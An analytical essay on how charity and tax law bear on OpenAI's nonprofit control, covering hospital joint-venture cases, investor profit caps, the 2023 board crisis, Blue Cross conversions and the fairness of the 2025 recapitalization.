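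The ownership limit would matter more. If the Foundation were a private foundation, it would have to reduce its 26% stake to at most 20%, which at the end of 2025 would have meant selling about $32 billion of stock. It would have to sell more if its directors and other insiders held voting shares. Its special right to appoint the board might also count as voting power, and the limit could then threaten its control of the company.

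The Foundation may find it hard to keep its public status once it has substantial income. Dividends count toward its total support but not its public support, so they reduce the public share. On the 2024 figures, about $14 million more in dividends or interest over five years would have lowered that share to a third. A single dividend of $205.4 million, as in the tax example, would have cut it to less than 4%, too low even for the more flexible version of the test. Gains from selling shares don't count as support at all, so the Foundation could sell stock without failing the test, as long as it spent the proceeds before they earned much interest.

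That may soon become practical, because a stock market listing would give the Foundation an easy way to sell shares. In a Fortune commentary (2026), critics warn investors that no 501(c)(3) charity has ever taken a company it controls public, and that many legal questions remain unresolved. A large gift from one donor wouldn't raise the public share much, because of the 2% limit. The Foundation would need many donors, and it may be hard to persuade ordinary people to give to the richest charity in the country.

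## Sharing profits with investors while the charity keeps control

When the Mozilla Foundation moved Firefox into a taxable company, it kept full ownership. In 2019, OpenAI put its main work into a company that owed part of its profits to outside investors. The IRS once treated such arrangements as incompatible with charity, because investors want a return and a charity may not serve private interests. It now accepts them if the charity keeps enough power to put its mission first. Cases involving a theater company and several hospitals tested how much power is enough.

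### One play, three investors

The Plumstead Theatre Society, a nonprofit in Los Angeles, agreed in 1977 to produce the play *First Monday in October* with the Kennedy Center in Washington. Each side had to put up half the money. Plumstead couldn't raise its half, so it formed a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the business and the limited partners only invest. Plumstead was the general partner and put in no capital. Two individuals and a film company invested $100,000 as limited partners in return for 63.5% of the play's profits or losses, and the play closed at a loss.

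The IRS refused the Plumstead Theatre Society an exemption, partly because it had sold part of its interest in a play to investors. Judge Wilbur disagreed in the U.S. Tax Court's *Plumstead Theatre Socy., Inc. v. Comm* (1980), because the price was reasonable and Plumstead didn't have to repay the investors out of its own funds. The investors also had no claim on its other plays and no say in how it was run. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the decision in *Plumstead Theatre Society, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1982), noting that the partnership agreement had reserved "full management control" to Plumstead.

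Plumstead shared only one play with investors, so it could have carried on as a charity even if they had spoiled that production. A charity that puts its only hospital into a partnership has no other charitable work to continue if the partnership goes wrong.

### Two hospitals that need money

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) compares two hypothetical charities. Each moves its hospital and all its other operating assets into a company that it owns jointly with a for-profit hospital chain. The company pays its owners in proportion to what each contributed, and both charities plan to spend their share on grants for health care. Because the companies are taxed as partnerships, the IRS treats what the hospital does as the charity's own activity, so whether each charity passes the operational test depends on how its hospital operates.

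One charity keeps its exemption. It appoints three of the company's five directors, and it intends to choose community leaders who do no business with the hospital. The governing documents require all five directors to put serving the community ahead of any duty to make money for the owners, and a court could enforce this. The directors decide on budgets, payouts, top executives and changes in services. A management company with no ties to either owner runs the hospital under a five-year contract, which can be renewed only if both sides agree.

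The other charity loses its exemption. The charity and the chain each appoint three directors. The documents describe a health care business and don't mention charity. A subsidiary of the chain manages the hospital, can renew its own contract every five years, and can sign any contract that isn't "unusually large" without asking the board. The chief executive and the chief financial officer used to work for the chain.

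The IRS objected that the charity with the 3–3 board could block a proposal but couldn't start a new service unless one of the chain's directors agreed. The charity's directors would also get most of their information from executives with ties to the chain. In *Update on Health Care Joint Venture Arrangements*, an IRS training text, Salins and Friedlander doubted that small changes could have made the arrangement acceptable. Even if the charity had decided on renewals, the manager would still have influenced which issues reached the board.

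The ruling made investors harder to find. California Healthline's *Hospital Joint Ventures* reported that the IRS had not yet found any whole-hospital venture that complied, and that observers doubted most for-profit companies would want less than equal control. *Rev. Rul. 98-15's impact* (Berger) reported that the Columbia/HCA chain and a health foundation in Arlington, Virginia, undid their venture mainly because the IRS would not approve it.

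### A surgery center in Redlands

A nonprofit hospital group in Redlands, California, wanted more room for outpatient surgery. In 1990 it joined a for-profit company, Surgical Care Affiliates (SCA), to buy 61% of a surgery center two blocks from its hospital. The group borrowed $796,829 of its $1,131,289 contribution from SCA. It then moved its stake into a new nonprofit, Redlands Surgical Services, whose only activity was holding that stake and which applied for tax exemption.

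Each side chose two of the four managing directors. If they disagreed, arbitrators decided, and they did not have to consider charitable purposes. An SCA affiliate managed the center for 6% of its gross revenue, under a contract that lasted at least fifteen years and that the same man signed for both parties.

Redlands argued that the center's conduct mattered, not who controlled it. Judge Thornton of the U.S. Tax Court rejected this argument in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1999). He reasoned that a charity can't be sure its only activity will serve charity if it gives up control of that activity to people who needn't put charity first. The center's conduct wouldn't have helped Redlands much anyway, because it gave no free care, and patients on Medi-Cal, California's insurance program for people with low incomes, accounted for 0.8% of its procedures. In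 2001, the Ninth Circuit adopted his finding in the same case that Redlands had "ceded effective control".

The hospital group's agreement to check the quality of the center's work depended on the center performing a set amount of surgery. The agreement ended after a year, and the record contained no sign that anyone had tried to replace it. Thornton considered this vivid evidence that Redlands lacked control. The AI equivalent would be a charity that lost its right to test a company's models whenever sales were low.

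The partners had also agreed not to offer newly invented outpatient procedures until the managing directors found, on reliable medical evidence, that they were safe outside a hospital. This resembles a rule against releasing an AI model before the board has seen the test results. Thornton treated it as a restriction on competition and found it hard to think of a charitable purpose for it, partly because it bound the hospital itself until 2020 and came with a ban on competing centers within 20 miles. A charity that wanted such a rule to count in its favor would do well to keep it separate from any clause that protects its partner's market.

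Redlands had used its votes to block several proposals to expand what the center did. Thornton gave this little weight, because a veto over new procedures doesn't affect how a center performs its existing ones. A veto is more useful in AI safety, where one of the main things a cautious owner would want to do is refuse to release a model. But a charity with only a veto couldn't order new tests or force the company to repair a model already on sale.

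### St. David's and the threat nobody believed

St. David's, a charity in Austin, Texas, put all its hospitals into a partnership with HCA in 1996. Its contract protected the charity better than the one at Redlands. The manager had to meet the community benefit standard, and St. David's could dismiss the chief executive without HCA's agreement. It could also end the management contract if the manager endangered its tax exemption, and in some circumstances it could ask to dissolve the partnership. The IRS audited St. David's in 1998 and decided that it was no longer exempt. A district court sided with St. David's and ordered the government to pay $951,569.83 toward the charity's legal costs.

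In *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003), the Fifth Circuit appeals court threw out that judgment. The judges didn't doubt that the hospitals did important work for Austin, but considered control the main issue. A court presumes that a partnership serves the for-profit partner's interest in profit if that partner has "either formal or effective control", and that it mainly serves the charity's purposes if the charity keeps control.

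The judges then considered whether St. David's could use its powers in practice. It chose only half the board, so it could block proposals but not force them through. The manager was an HCA subsidiary whose contract ran until 2050. St. David's could sue if the manager neglected charity, but the judges doubted that it would go to court over every bad decision. The chief executive was supposed to report each year on charity care, but nobody seems to have written a report until the IRS began its audit, and St. David's never punished him for the missing reports.

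The judges were most skeptical of St. David's threat to dissolve the partnership. After a dissolution, neither partner could compete in Austin for two years. That would have mattered little to HCA, which ran 180 hospitals around the country, but St. David's had no business anywhere else and would in effect have ceased to exist. HCA therefore had little reason to take the threat seriously.

The appeals court sent the case back for trial, and in March 2004 a jury decided that St. David's was still exempt, according to Mondaq's *IRS Preserves Right to Appeal St. David's Decision*. The government dropped its appeal, which spared the hospital a bill of nearly $40 million, according to Health Law Blog's *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004). Even so, Woods (2004), in *The Fifth Circuit's Decision in St. David's Health Care System*, called the appeals court's ruling a significant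 victory for the IRS, which has since been able to cite it on the question of control.

These decisions require a charity to hold real power to put its mission ahead of profit, but not always a majority of the board. Aprill and colleagues describe a 2004 IRS ruling about a university that owned half of a company offering video training to teachers and chose half its directors. The university kept its exemption. It alone approved the curriculum, the instructors and the standard for passing, and the company was a small part of its work. An AI charity might likewise share the board of a minor venture equally with investors if it alone decided which tests a model had to pass.

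### OpenAI's 2019 company

Under the structure that OpenAI (2019) announced, the charity's board controlled the whole business. Three of the board's eight members, including Altman, were employees. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake at one time, and members with a stake couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

The agreements that OpenAI's investors and employees signed opened with a notice, quoted by Aprill and colleagues, that the company might never make a profit and was free to spend any or all of its cash on research and development, with no obligation to investors. The board could therefore have spent $5 million or $500 million on testing a model, and investors would have had little basis for complaining that it had broken a promise. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organization that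 shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritize safety.

OpenAI didn't strictly have to follow the IRS's joint-venture rulings in the operating company, which paid tax as a corporation. Aprill and colleagues note that OpenAI largely followed them anyway, and that it told the IRS its partnership agreement put exempt purposes ahead of the other partners' profits.

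| Venture | Charity's power over decisions | Daily manager | Written duty to put the mission first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumstead's play | Sole general partner | The charity | None cited | Exempt |
| Hospital with the 3–2 board | Majority | Unrelated company | Yes | Exempt |
| Hospital with the 3–3 board | Half | Chain's subsidiary | No | Not exempt |
| Redlands | Half | Partner's affiliate | No | Not exempt |
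| St. David's | Half | Partner's subsidiary | Duty to meet the community benefit standard | Exempt, by a jury's verdict |
| OpenAI, 2019 | All | The company's own executives | Yes | No court ruling on exemption |

OpenAI's charity had more formal power than any of the hospitals, but its board relied mainly on the executives who ran the company for information about it. Many of the people who worked for those executives expected to share in the company's profits. The IRS had a similar concern about the hospital with the 3–3 board, whose directors would have depended on executives loyal to the chain.

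### How high the caps were

Besides giving the charity control, OpenAI limited what investors could earn. Jones calls the limit "theoretical, at best". Microsoft invested $13 billion, and he reasons that a cap of 100 times its investment would have let it collect up to $1.3 trillion.

That figure is almost certainly too high. OpenAI set the cap of 100 times for its first round of investors only, and said it expected lower multiples later. Microsoft wasn't in the first round, according to Fortune (2019). It invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

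Evidence from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI also suggests that Jones's figure of 100 times the investment is too high. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion on its roughly $13 billion investment, or about seven times its money, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). A target isn't necessarily a cap, but a company that could have earned 100 times its money would probably have planned for more than seven. If $92 billion was close to the real limit, Jones's figure is about fourteen times too high.

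The cap also covered only part of what Microsoft earned. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman day 9* (2026), Microsoft had an exclusive license to sell OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI paid it for cloud computing and gave it a share of profits in addition to its investment return. The cloud payments grow as more people use OpenAI's models, so Microsoft would have had a reason to want quick releases even after reaching its cap.

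### What a cap does to an investor's choices

Suppose an investor puts in an amount *I* and receives a share *s* of whatever the company pays out, up to *c* times the investment. If the company pays out a total of *V*, the investor gets

payoff = min(*sV*, *cI*).

If an investor puts in *I* for a share *s* of the company's payouts, capped at *c* times the investment, the cap takes effect once total payouts *V* exceed *cI*/*s*. Someone who invests $1 billion for a 10% share with a cap of 100 times can collect at most $100 billion, so the cap takes effect only if the company pays out more than $1 trillion. Below that, the investor gets ten cents of every extra dollar, like an ordinary shareholder with a 10% stake.

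*I*/*s* is the value the deal puts on the whole company, here $10 billion, so the cap matters only if total payouts exceed *c* times that value. A cap of seven times lowers that threshold from $1 trillion to $70 billion.

Now suppose the company has a finished model that may be dangerous. If it spends a year testing and repairing the model, it will certainly pay out $80 billion. If it releases the model immediately, it has a 50% chance of paying out $200 billion and a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. The investor owns 10%.

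| Investor's cap | Payoff from testing first | Average payoff from releasing now | Better for the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 billion | $10 billion | Release now |
| 100 times | $8 billion | $10 billion | Release now |
| 7 times | $7 billion | $3.5 billion | Test first |

The cap of seven times makes the investor cautious because most of the $200 billion prize would go to somebody else, while the investor would still lose everything in a disaster. The cap of 100 times has no effect, since neither outcome comes near $1 trillion. A cap makes an investor more cautious when the careful choice already brings the investor to the cap or close to it. It doesn't have this effect when the company is struggling. If testing first led to a payout of only $20 billion, and releasing now offered an even chance of $70 billion, the investor with the cap of seven times would expect $2 billion from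 testing and $3.5 billion from releasing.

The example leaves out time. A cap limits the total return but not how fast the investor earns it. An investor who receives seven times the investment after five years has earned about 48% a year, but only about 21% a year if it takes ten. An investor who is sure to reach the cap would therefore still dislike a delay, and the company couldn't make up for it later with a larger payment. According to the same forum post, the press reported that OpenAI's caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI hadn't acknowledged. That would double the caps in about four years. The increase was a concession to investors, but it would also have greatly reduced the loss from waiting for an investor who had reached the cap.

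The caps may also have pushed OpenAI's charity toward risk, because it was to receive everything above them. Suppose that in the example the investors and employees together receive the first $80 billion and the charity gets the rest. The charity then gets nothing if the company tests first, but has an even chance of $120 billion if the company releases the model immediately. So the charity, which had the duty to be careful, would have the most to gain from immediate release. Its directors couldn't have kept the money, and their duty to the mission came first, but without that duty the caps could have made the charity more reckless than its investors.

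Jones concludes that OpenAI's investors sacrificed no more than they would have in an ordinary start-up. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, had made a similar point about the first round, comparing a 100-fold return to what early investors make from a very successful company. Jones is probably right about the first-round investors. He is puzzled that later investors insisted on removing a limit on returns that they might never reach, and he puts it down to selfishness.

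A single-digit cap gives a simpler explanation. If Microsoft's limit was $92 billion and it received 49% of payouts, as Aprill and colleagues report, the cap would have taken effect above roughly $188 billion in total payouts. By March 2025 investors valued the company at $300 billion, so they could foresee reaching the limit. OpenAI dropped the caps in its recapitalization that October.

### November 2023

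The board's power was tested most severely when it dismissed Altman. According to the press reports that Aprill and colleagues collected, the directors believed he wasn't open with them and that this kept them from supervising the company. Some also worried he was putting growth ahead of safety. Toner had co-written a report arguing that the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to speed up or get around their own safety reviews, and the report apparently caused a conflict with Altman before the dismissal. Altman returned within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

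The board may have had legal control without practical control. Jones writes that Microsoft engineered Altman's return, and that its economic control proved "more potent" than the charity's legal control. Neither the charity nor the company could operate without its researchers, so in his view the directors had no choice. Aprill and colleagues suggest that Altman had gathered so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that he, rather than the board, was in charge.

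Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported part of this when he testified in May 2026. According to The American Bazaar, he said he had feared that the employees would leave "en masse", which would have been bad for OpenAI and "obviously bad for Microsoft", and that he needed to help Altman return. He also testified that his responsibility was to Microsoft's shareholders. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it had offered the researchers jobs and already had a license to OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held firm, they might have kept a company with few staff while the same people did the same work at Microsoft, outside the charity's control. St. David's had been in much the same position with HCA, which could survive a break when St. David's could not.

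The other reading is that the board could have won but handled its power badly. Nadella supported this too, calling the episode "amateur city" and supposing that jealousy or poor communication lay behind it. He was hardly neutral, since he had $13 billion of his shareholders' money to protect, but others also found the dismissal hard to understand. The directors said very little about their reasons, then or later. Employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk without a proper explanation. The board might have kept more employees on its side if it had shown them specific examples of what Altman had concealed and had warned Microsoft in advance.

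Aprill and colleagues defend the dismissal itself. They argue that the directors were doing their job if they were judging whether Altman was managing the company to advance its charitable purposes, even if they judged him wrongly. Money doesn't fully explain how people behaved either. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder on the board, also had a stake, which he valued at about $7 billion when he testified in 2026. He still voted for the dismissal, though he changed sides within days.

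Both readings are probably partly right. A better explanation might have persuaded some of the staff, but it wouldn't have removed their financial stakes or Microsoft's job offers. To show that the board's clumsiness was the main problem, one would have to explain why employees about to sell their shares would have accepted the same decision from a more skillful board.

The IRS could have argued that the episode showed Microsoft had "effective control" of OpenAI, which would have put OpenAI's exemption in doubt under the Fifth Circuit's rule. That argument would have been hard to win, because judges have based findings of effective control on board seats, management contracts and debts, and Microsoft had no board seat and didn't manage the company. OpenAI's directors had also dismissed their chief executive, while St. David's never punished its chief executive over a missing report.

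Dismissing a chief executive is also a poor way to make most safety decisions, because it forces everyone in the company to take sides at once. The university in the 2004 ruling could reject a bad course without dismissing anybody. OpenAI's board could presumably have held back a model in the same way, and few employees would have resigned over a month's delay. But the board would have had to know which model to hold back, and the directors who dismissed Altman didn't trust him to tell them.

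## What a charity must receive when its business is converted

When OpenAI dropped the caps on its investors' returns in October 2025, its charity gave up its claim to everything the business might have paid out above those caps. A charity must get fair value when it gives up such a claim to investors, and charity law also limits how it may use what it receives.

### Price and purpose

Lawyers call the transfer of a charity's business to for-profit ownership a conversion. Tax law requires a charity's assets to stay in the charitable sector, so the company taking over the business generally has to pay fair market value (Fortune, 2024). If a charity sells a hospital worth $200 million to a company for $50 million, the company's owners gain $150 million that donors and taxpayers had set aside for patients. The directors who agreed to the price have probably breached their duty to the charity,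 and the state attorney general can sue.

A fair price preserves the amount of the charity's wealth, but it doesn't ensure that the wealth is still used for the charity's purpose. A doctrine called cy pres, Norman French for "as close as possible", limits changes to that purpose. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a program on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), explains that a charity may change its purpose only if the old one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. A court has to authorize the change after hearing from the attorney general, and the assets must then go to a purpose reasonably near the original. For example, a charity that ran a polio hospital could probably treat other childhood diseases once vaccines had left it without polio patients, but it couldn't build an opera house.

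A sale can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. OpenAI's nonprofit was set up to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and it did this by controlling a company that builds AI. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* argues that the nonprofit could do a great deal of good with $40 billion and still not be doing that job, which implies that no price would have been high enough.

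### Blue Cross of California

The largest American precedents come from health insurance. Doctors and hospitals founded the Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans in the 1930s as charitable organizations that insured anyone, sick or healthy, at a uniform rate, and the plans received tax breaks in return. In 1994 their national association began to let for-profit companies own member plans, and many plans converted to for-profit status or were sold.

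Blue Cross of California had moved first, transferring most of its assets to a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. State regulators approved this without requiring any payment to charity. The state's Department of Corporations later decided that it had made a mistake, and its commissioner, Gary Mendoza, refused Blue Cross's offer to give $100 million to a charitable foundation. According to *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), a survey of these conversions by the consumer group Community Catalyst, Blue Cross eventually agreed to hand over all its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion. The money endowed two new organizations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

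The $3.2 billion was an estimate, largely of the value of WellPoint stock, of which Blue Cross owned 80%. Mendoza approved the figure in September 1995 as part of a merger that then collapsed. Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Shareholders OK Blue Cross Merger* (1996) reports that the foundations would receive $3 billion under the replacement plan. WellPoint shareholders got $10 in cash and two-thirds of a new share for each old one, so Blue Cross's 80 million shares brought in $800 million in cash, and most of the rest stayed in stock.

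Some evidence suggests that even $3.2 billion was low. Before the merger, Blue Cross's directors had rejected a $4.8 billion offer for WellPoint from a competitor, Blue Shield of California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off*. Eighty percent of that would have been $3.84 billion. A rejected offer is weak evidence, though, since it may have come with conditions that made it worth less.

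*Stinging the Blues*, a report in Governing, a magazine about state government, found that WellPoint's share price had tripled since the conversion, despite the payment. By then the foundations had given away more than $600 million and still held more than $4 billion. They also had their own leadership. A consortium of executive search firms helped choose the California Endowment's board, and the state had hired consultants to advise on how to govern both foundations.

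Other states did much worse. The law was much the same everywhere, but regulators had to insist on it. Nevada's regulators let their plan pass to Colorado's without valuing it, and Nevada received $1.5 million for a children's health foundation. Virginia negotiated $175 million but put it into the state's general fund to relieve debt, which is hardly the nearest purpose to health insurance. *Stinging the Blues* attributes part of California's success to WellPoint's political blunders, including an insult to a leading legislator.

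### CareFirst's bonuses and Colorado's bidders

CareFirst was the nonprofit parent of the Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia. In January 2002 it applied to become a for-profit company and merge with WellPoint, which had offered about $1.3 billion. Insurance commissioners in all three places had to approve the deal. Maryland's commissioner refused in March 2003, objecting to the price and to the bonuses that CareFirst's executives would have received, and WellPoint withdrew. Maryland then passed a law that imposed a moratorium on conversion and was meant to make CareFirst a more responsive nonprofit.

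The bonuses mattered to the price as well as to public opinion. Suppose executives will share $50 million if a sale closes, whatever the buyer pays. If they accept $1.3 billion when another buyer would have paid $1.5 billion, the charity loses $200 million but their bonuses stay the same. The price they negotiate is therefore poor evidence of what the business is worth.

Competing bids are better evidence of a company's value. In Colorado, the insurer Anthem promised $100 million to a new health foundation, then raised this to $155 million after other companies became interested. Jack Ehnes, a former state insurance commissioner, thought that bidding probably measured a company's value better than hearings or an audit. However, the Colorado plan had already signed a loan agreement with Anthem that would charge it a $6 million fee and more interest if it chose another buyer. WellPoint withdrew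 its bid when the plan wouldn't say whether those terms would apply.

### OpenAI's first plan and Musk's bid

In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, and could demand it back with 9% interest if the company didn't change its structure within two years, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*. In December OpenAI announced a plan that would end the nonprofit's control. In exchange the nonprofit would get a minority stake and use it for charitable work in health care, education and science. Press reports valued the stake at $37.5 billion or $40 billion.

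Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, promised that the nonprofit would receive "full value". The nonprofit's latest tax return listed net assets of $21 million (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's lawsuit could be the least of OpenAI's problems*), but valuation experts couldn't say whether its true value was closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, partly because the agreements dividing up the profits were private. The nonprofit had told the IRS that it had no controlled entities, which Chan Loui took to mean that it was entitled to at most half of future profits. That would have limited its financial claim to $78.5 billion. But the charity's share was designed to grow as investors reached their caps, so one year's form may not have reflected much of the claim's value.

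The nonprofit's control of the company also had value, which Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen put at 20% of the company, or about $31 billion. If he was right, an offer of $37.5 billion left only about $6 billion for the nonprofit's claim on profits. Lawyers disagreed about whether the nonprofit had to receive anything for control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel of an investment firm, saw no duty to pay for it separately. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who had studied nonprofit hospitals, believed the charity had to be compensated for everything of value it lost.

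*OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* gives an example of a price that looks fair but leaves most of the gain to the buyers. Suppose the business is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit's control and $100 billion without it. A new company could buy it by giving the nonprofit 40% of its own shares, which would be worth $40 billion after the deal. The price looks fair because it is $10 billion more than the business was worth under the nonprofit's control. But the new owners would gain $60 billion without putting in any money.

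The $70 billion increase matters for safety because some of it is what investors would pay to remove a board that might turn down profits, for instance by holding back a model. People who might be harmed by that model don't bid, so the market price of control leaves out what the board's control is worth to them. A regulator who checks only the price could therefore approve the sale of a safeguard for no more than investors gain from removing it.

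In February 2025 OpenAI's board rejected a $97.4 billion bid led by Elon Musk. Musk was suing OpenAI and owned a competitor, so he may have bid mainly to make the conversion harder. The bid did make it harder, because the board would have had to explain why it was then accepting $40 billion from its own company's backers. The board could reasonably have answered that a charity with a mission to make AI safe may turn down a higher bid from a buyer it doesn't trust.

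### Keeping control and giving up the caps

OpenAI's board changed its plan on May 5, 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit would keep control, and the business would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock. In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that the profit caps had made sense when it looked as if one AI company might dominate, but not in a world with many. He called the change "not a sale".

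That description was fair about control, but the charity was still exchanging one financial asset for another. In September, Taylor announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the charity's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. The October recapitalization gave it 26% of a company valued at $500 billion, or $130 billion. It also received a warrant for extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year.

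The nonprofit got $32.6 billion more than Musk had offered and kept control of the company. But the company's valuation had more than tripled since the 2024 funding round, and the nonprofit's share was about the same as the press had reported before the reversal.

### Why the old claim was like an option

A call option is a right to buy something at a fixed price. It pays nothing if the thing is worth less than that price, and it pays the difference if the thing is worth more. The nonprofit's old claim was similar, because it entitled the nonprofit to little until the investors had reached their caps, and to everything after that.

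As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the nonprofit owned all of the company's value above $1 trillion and none below, and swapped this for 26% of the whole. The company could turn out to be worth $0.2 trillion, $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The example leaves out the warrant, the value of control and the cost of waiting.

| Company's eventual value | Old claim | 26% of the company |
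|---|---|---|
| $0.2 trillion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| Average, with chances of 70%, 25% and 5% | $450 billion | $231 billion |
| Average, with chances of 74%, 25% and 1% | $90 billion | $129 billion |

The nonprofit gave up nearly half the value of its claim if the $10 trillion outcome had a 5% chance, but gained $39 billion if it had a 1% chance. If the chance of the middle outcome stays at 25%, the swap is even when the chance of the largest outcome is about 1.6%. The fairness of the deal could therefore depend on whether that chance is 1% or 2%, and I doubt that any investment bank can tell the difference.

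The level at which the nonprofit's claim began matters just as much. The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated in 2024 that the investors' caps totaled about $272 billion. If the old claim began there, it would be worth $668 billion in the first case and $279 billion in the second, so 26% would be too little in both. But new investment would have raised that total, and so would the reported 20% annual increase in the caps, which alone would have taken it past $1 trillion in a little over seven years.

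The warrant gave back some of what the nonprofit had lost in the best outcomes. If OpenAI issued no more shares, the share price would have risen tenfold once the company was worth $5 trillion, so in the example the warrant would pay only in the $10 trillion case. If that case has a 5% chance, the warrant would have to raise the nonprofit's share of the company from 26% to about 70% to make up the shortfall. OpenAI hasn't published the formula, but at the end of 2025 the nonprofit carried the warrant on its books at $26.8 billion, about 5% of the company's value at the time, which suggests that the warrant would raise its share by much less than that.

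### Who thought the deal was fair

OpenAI's case rests partly on procedure. The nonprofit's board had independent financial advisors and voted unanimously. The unanimous vote doesn't prove much, because almost all the directors were also going to sit on the company's board. Their conflict of interest was less serious than that of CareFirst's executives, who would have collected bonuses, but the two boards still weren't independent parties bargaining with each other.

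OpenAI's argument about timing is stronger. The old claim might have paid nothing for decades, since the company could reinvest everything it earned, and the claim would have been very hard for the nonprofit to sell. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said that with the new stake "great things can start happening much sooner", according to OpenAI's write-up of the event. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said at the same event that the new structure made it easier to raise the huge sums needed for computing power. In the toy example, the nonprofit is better off with ordinary stock in every outcome except the largest, so it has a better chance of having money to spend.

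The attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted the deal, but neither published a valuation with the announcement. Delaware's Kathy Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as her own advisor, and one of her three stated aims was fair financial treatment of the nonprofit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her statement that she did not object does not amount to a finding that 26% was the right share. California's Rob Bonta said he had secured concessions to keep charitable assets in use for their intended purpose (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). His agreement with OpenAI included the board's own assurance that the deal was fair.

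Because the nonprofit kept its mission and its control, the attorneys general didn't have to take the harder cy pres question to court. Under the December 2024 plan, OpenAI would probably have argued that its old purpose had become impracticable because investors wouldn't fund a company that a charity controlled. Chan Loui thought this argument could be answered, because the purpose was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and the nonprofit could have pursued it more slowly with less money.

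The harshest critic of the price was the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he estimated the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thought a case could be made for more than $500 billion. The lower figure implies that the nonprofit had owned more than 76% of a $500 billion company, which is possible if most of the company's value lay in very large future profits. The higher figure can't be right at that valuation, because everyone else's shares were worth $370 billion. It would require a much more valuable company, such as one listed at the $1 trillion he expected.

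Mowshowitz's objection to OpenAI's reasons is more convincing than his arithmetic. If new investors needed uncapped shares, OpenAI could have sold them those and left the old investors' caps in place. He also doubted that the investors would have asked for refunds, since those who bought at $157 billion would have been trading an investment that had more than tripled for their money back with 9% interest. OpenAI might reply that it needed the consent of Microsoft and other holders to simplify its structure, and that they wouldn't have given it for nothing. That may be true, and it would explain why the charity had to pay them, but it doesn't show that the amount was fair. Mowshowitz was fairly pleased with the powers that the nonprofit kept, and thought they would matter more than the money if they lasted.

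Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted something closer to the Blue Cross settlement. It had asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent organization, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. That would have removed the conflict of interest between the two boards, but it might also have ended the charity's power over the company. The Blue Cross foundations, for example, had money but didn't run WellPoint. To remove the conflict and keep that power, the attorneys general would have had to give the independent organization the special voting rights along with the stock.

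### An endowment in one company's stock

The OpenAI Foundation's stake, including the warrant, was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. In December 2026, The New York Times described the tax filing and said the figure had almost certainly risen since.

The OpenAI Foundation gave $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. That comparison is a little unfair because the foundation had owned the stock for only two months. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It has promised $25 billion in total for work on health and "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI risks. Safety researchers at universities and small nonprofits could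 benefit a good deal.

The swap also changed the charity's financial incentives, making it more cautious in one respect. In the earlier example of a possibly dangerous model, the charity got nothing under the caps if the company tested first, and immediate release was worth $60 billion more to it on average. With 26% of the payouts, immediate release is worth only $5.2 billion more on average, because the charity now has something to lose if the company fails.

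Ordinary delays are different. Suppose OpenAI postpones a model for safety reasons and its market value falls from $500 billion to $450 billion. Under the old arrangement the charity lost little unless the delay made a very large success less likely. Now it loses $13 billion, about thirteen times the grants it approved in those eight months. Directors who vote for the delay have to accept that loss, and they may care a great deal about the medical research the money would have paid for. The attorneys general required the company's directors to leave shareholders' returns out of safety decisions, but it's harder to make a director of a health charity disregard what the charity could do with $13 billion.

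A disaster caused by one of OpenAI's models would probably also wipe out much of the endowment, just when people most needed the money the Foundation had meant to spend on protecting them from AI.

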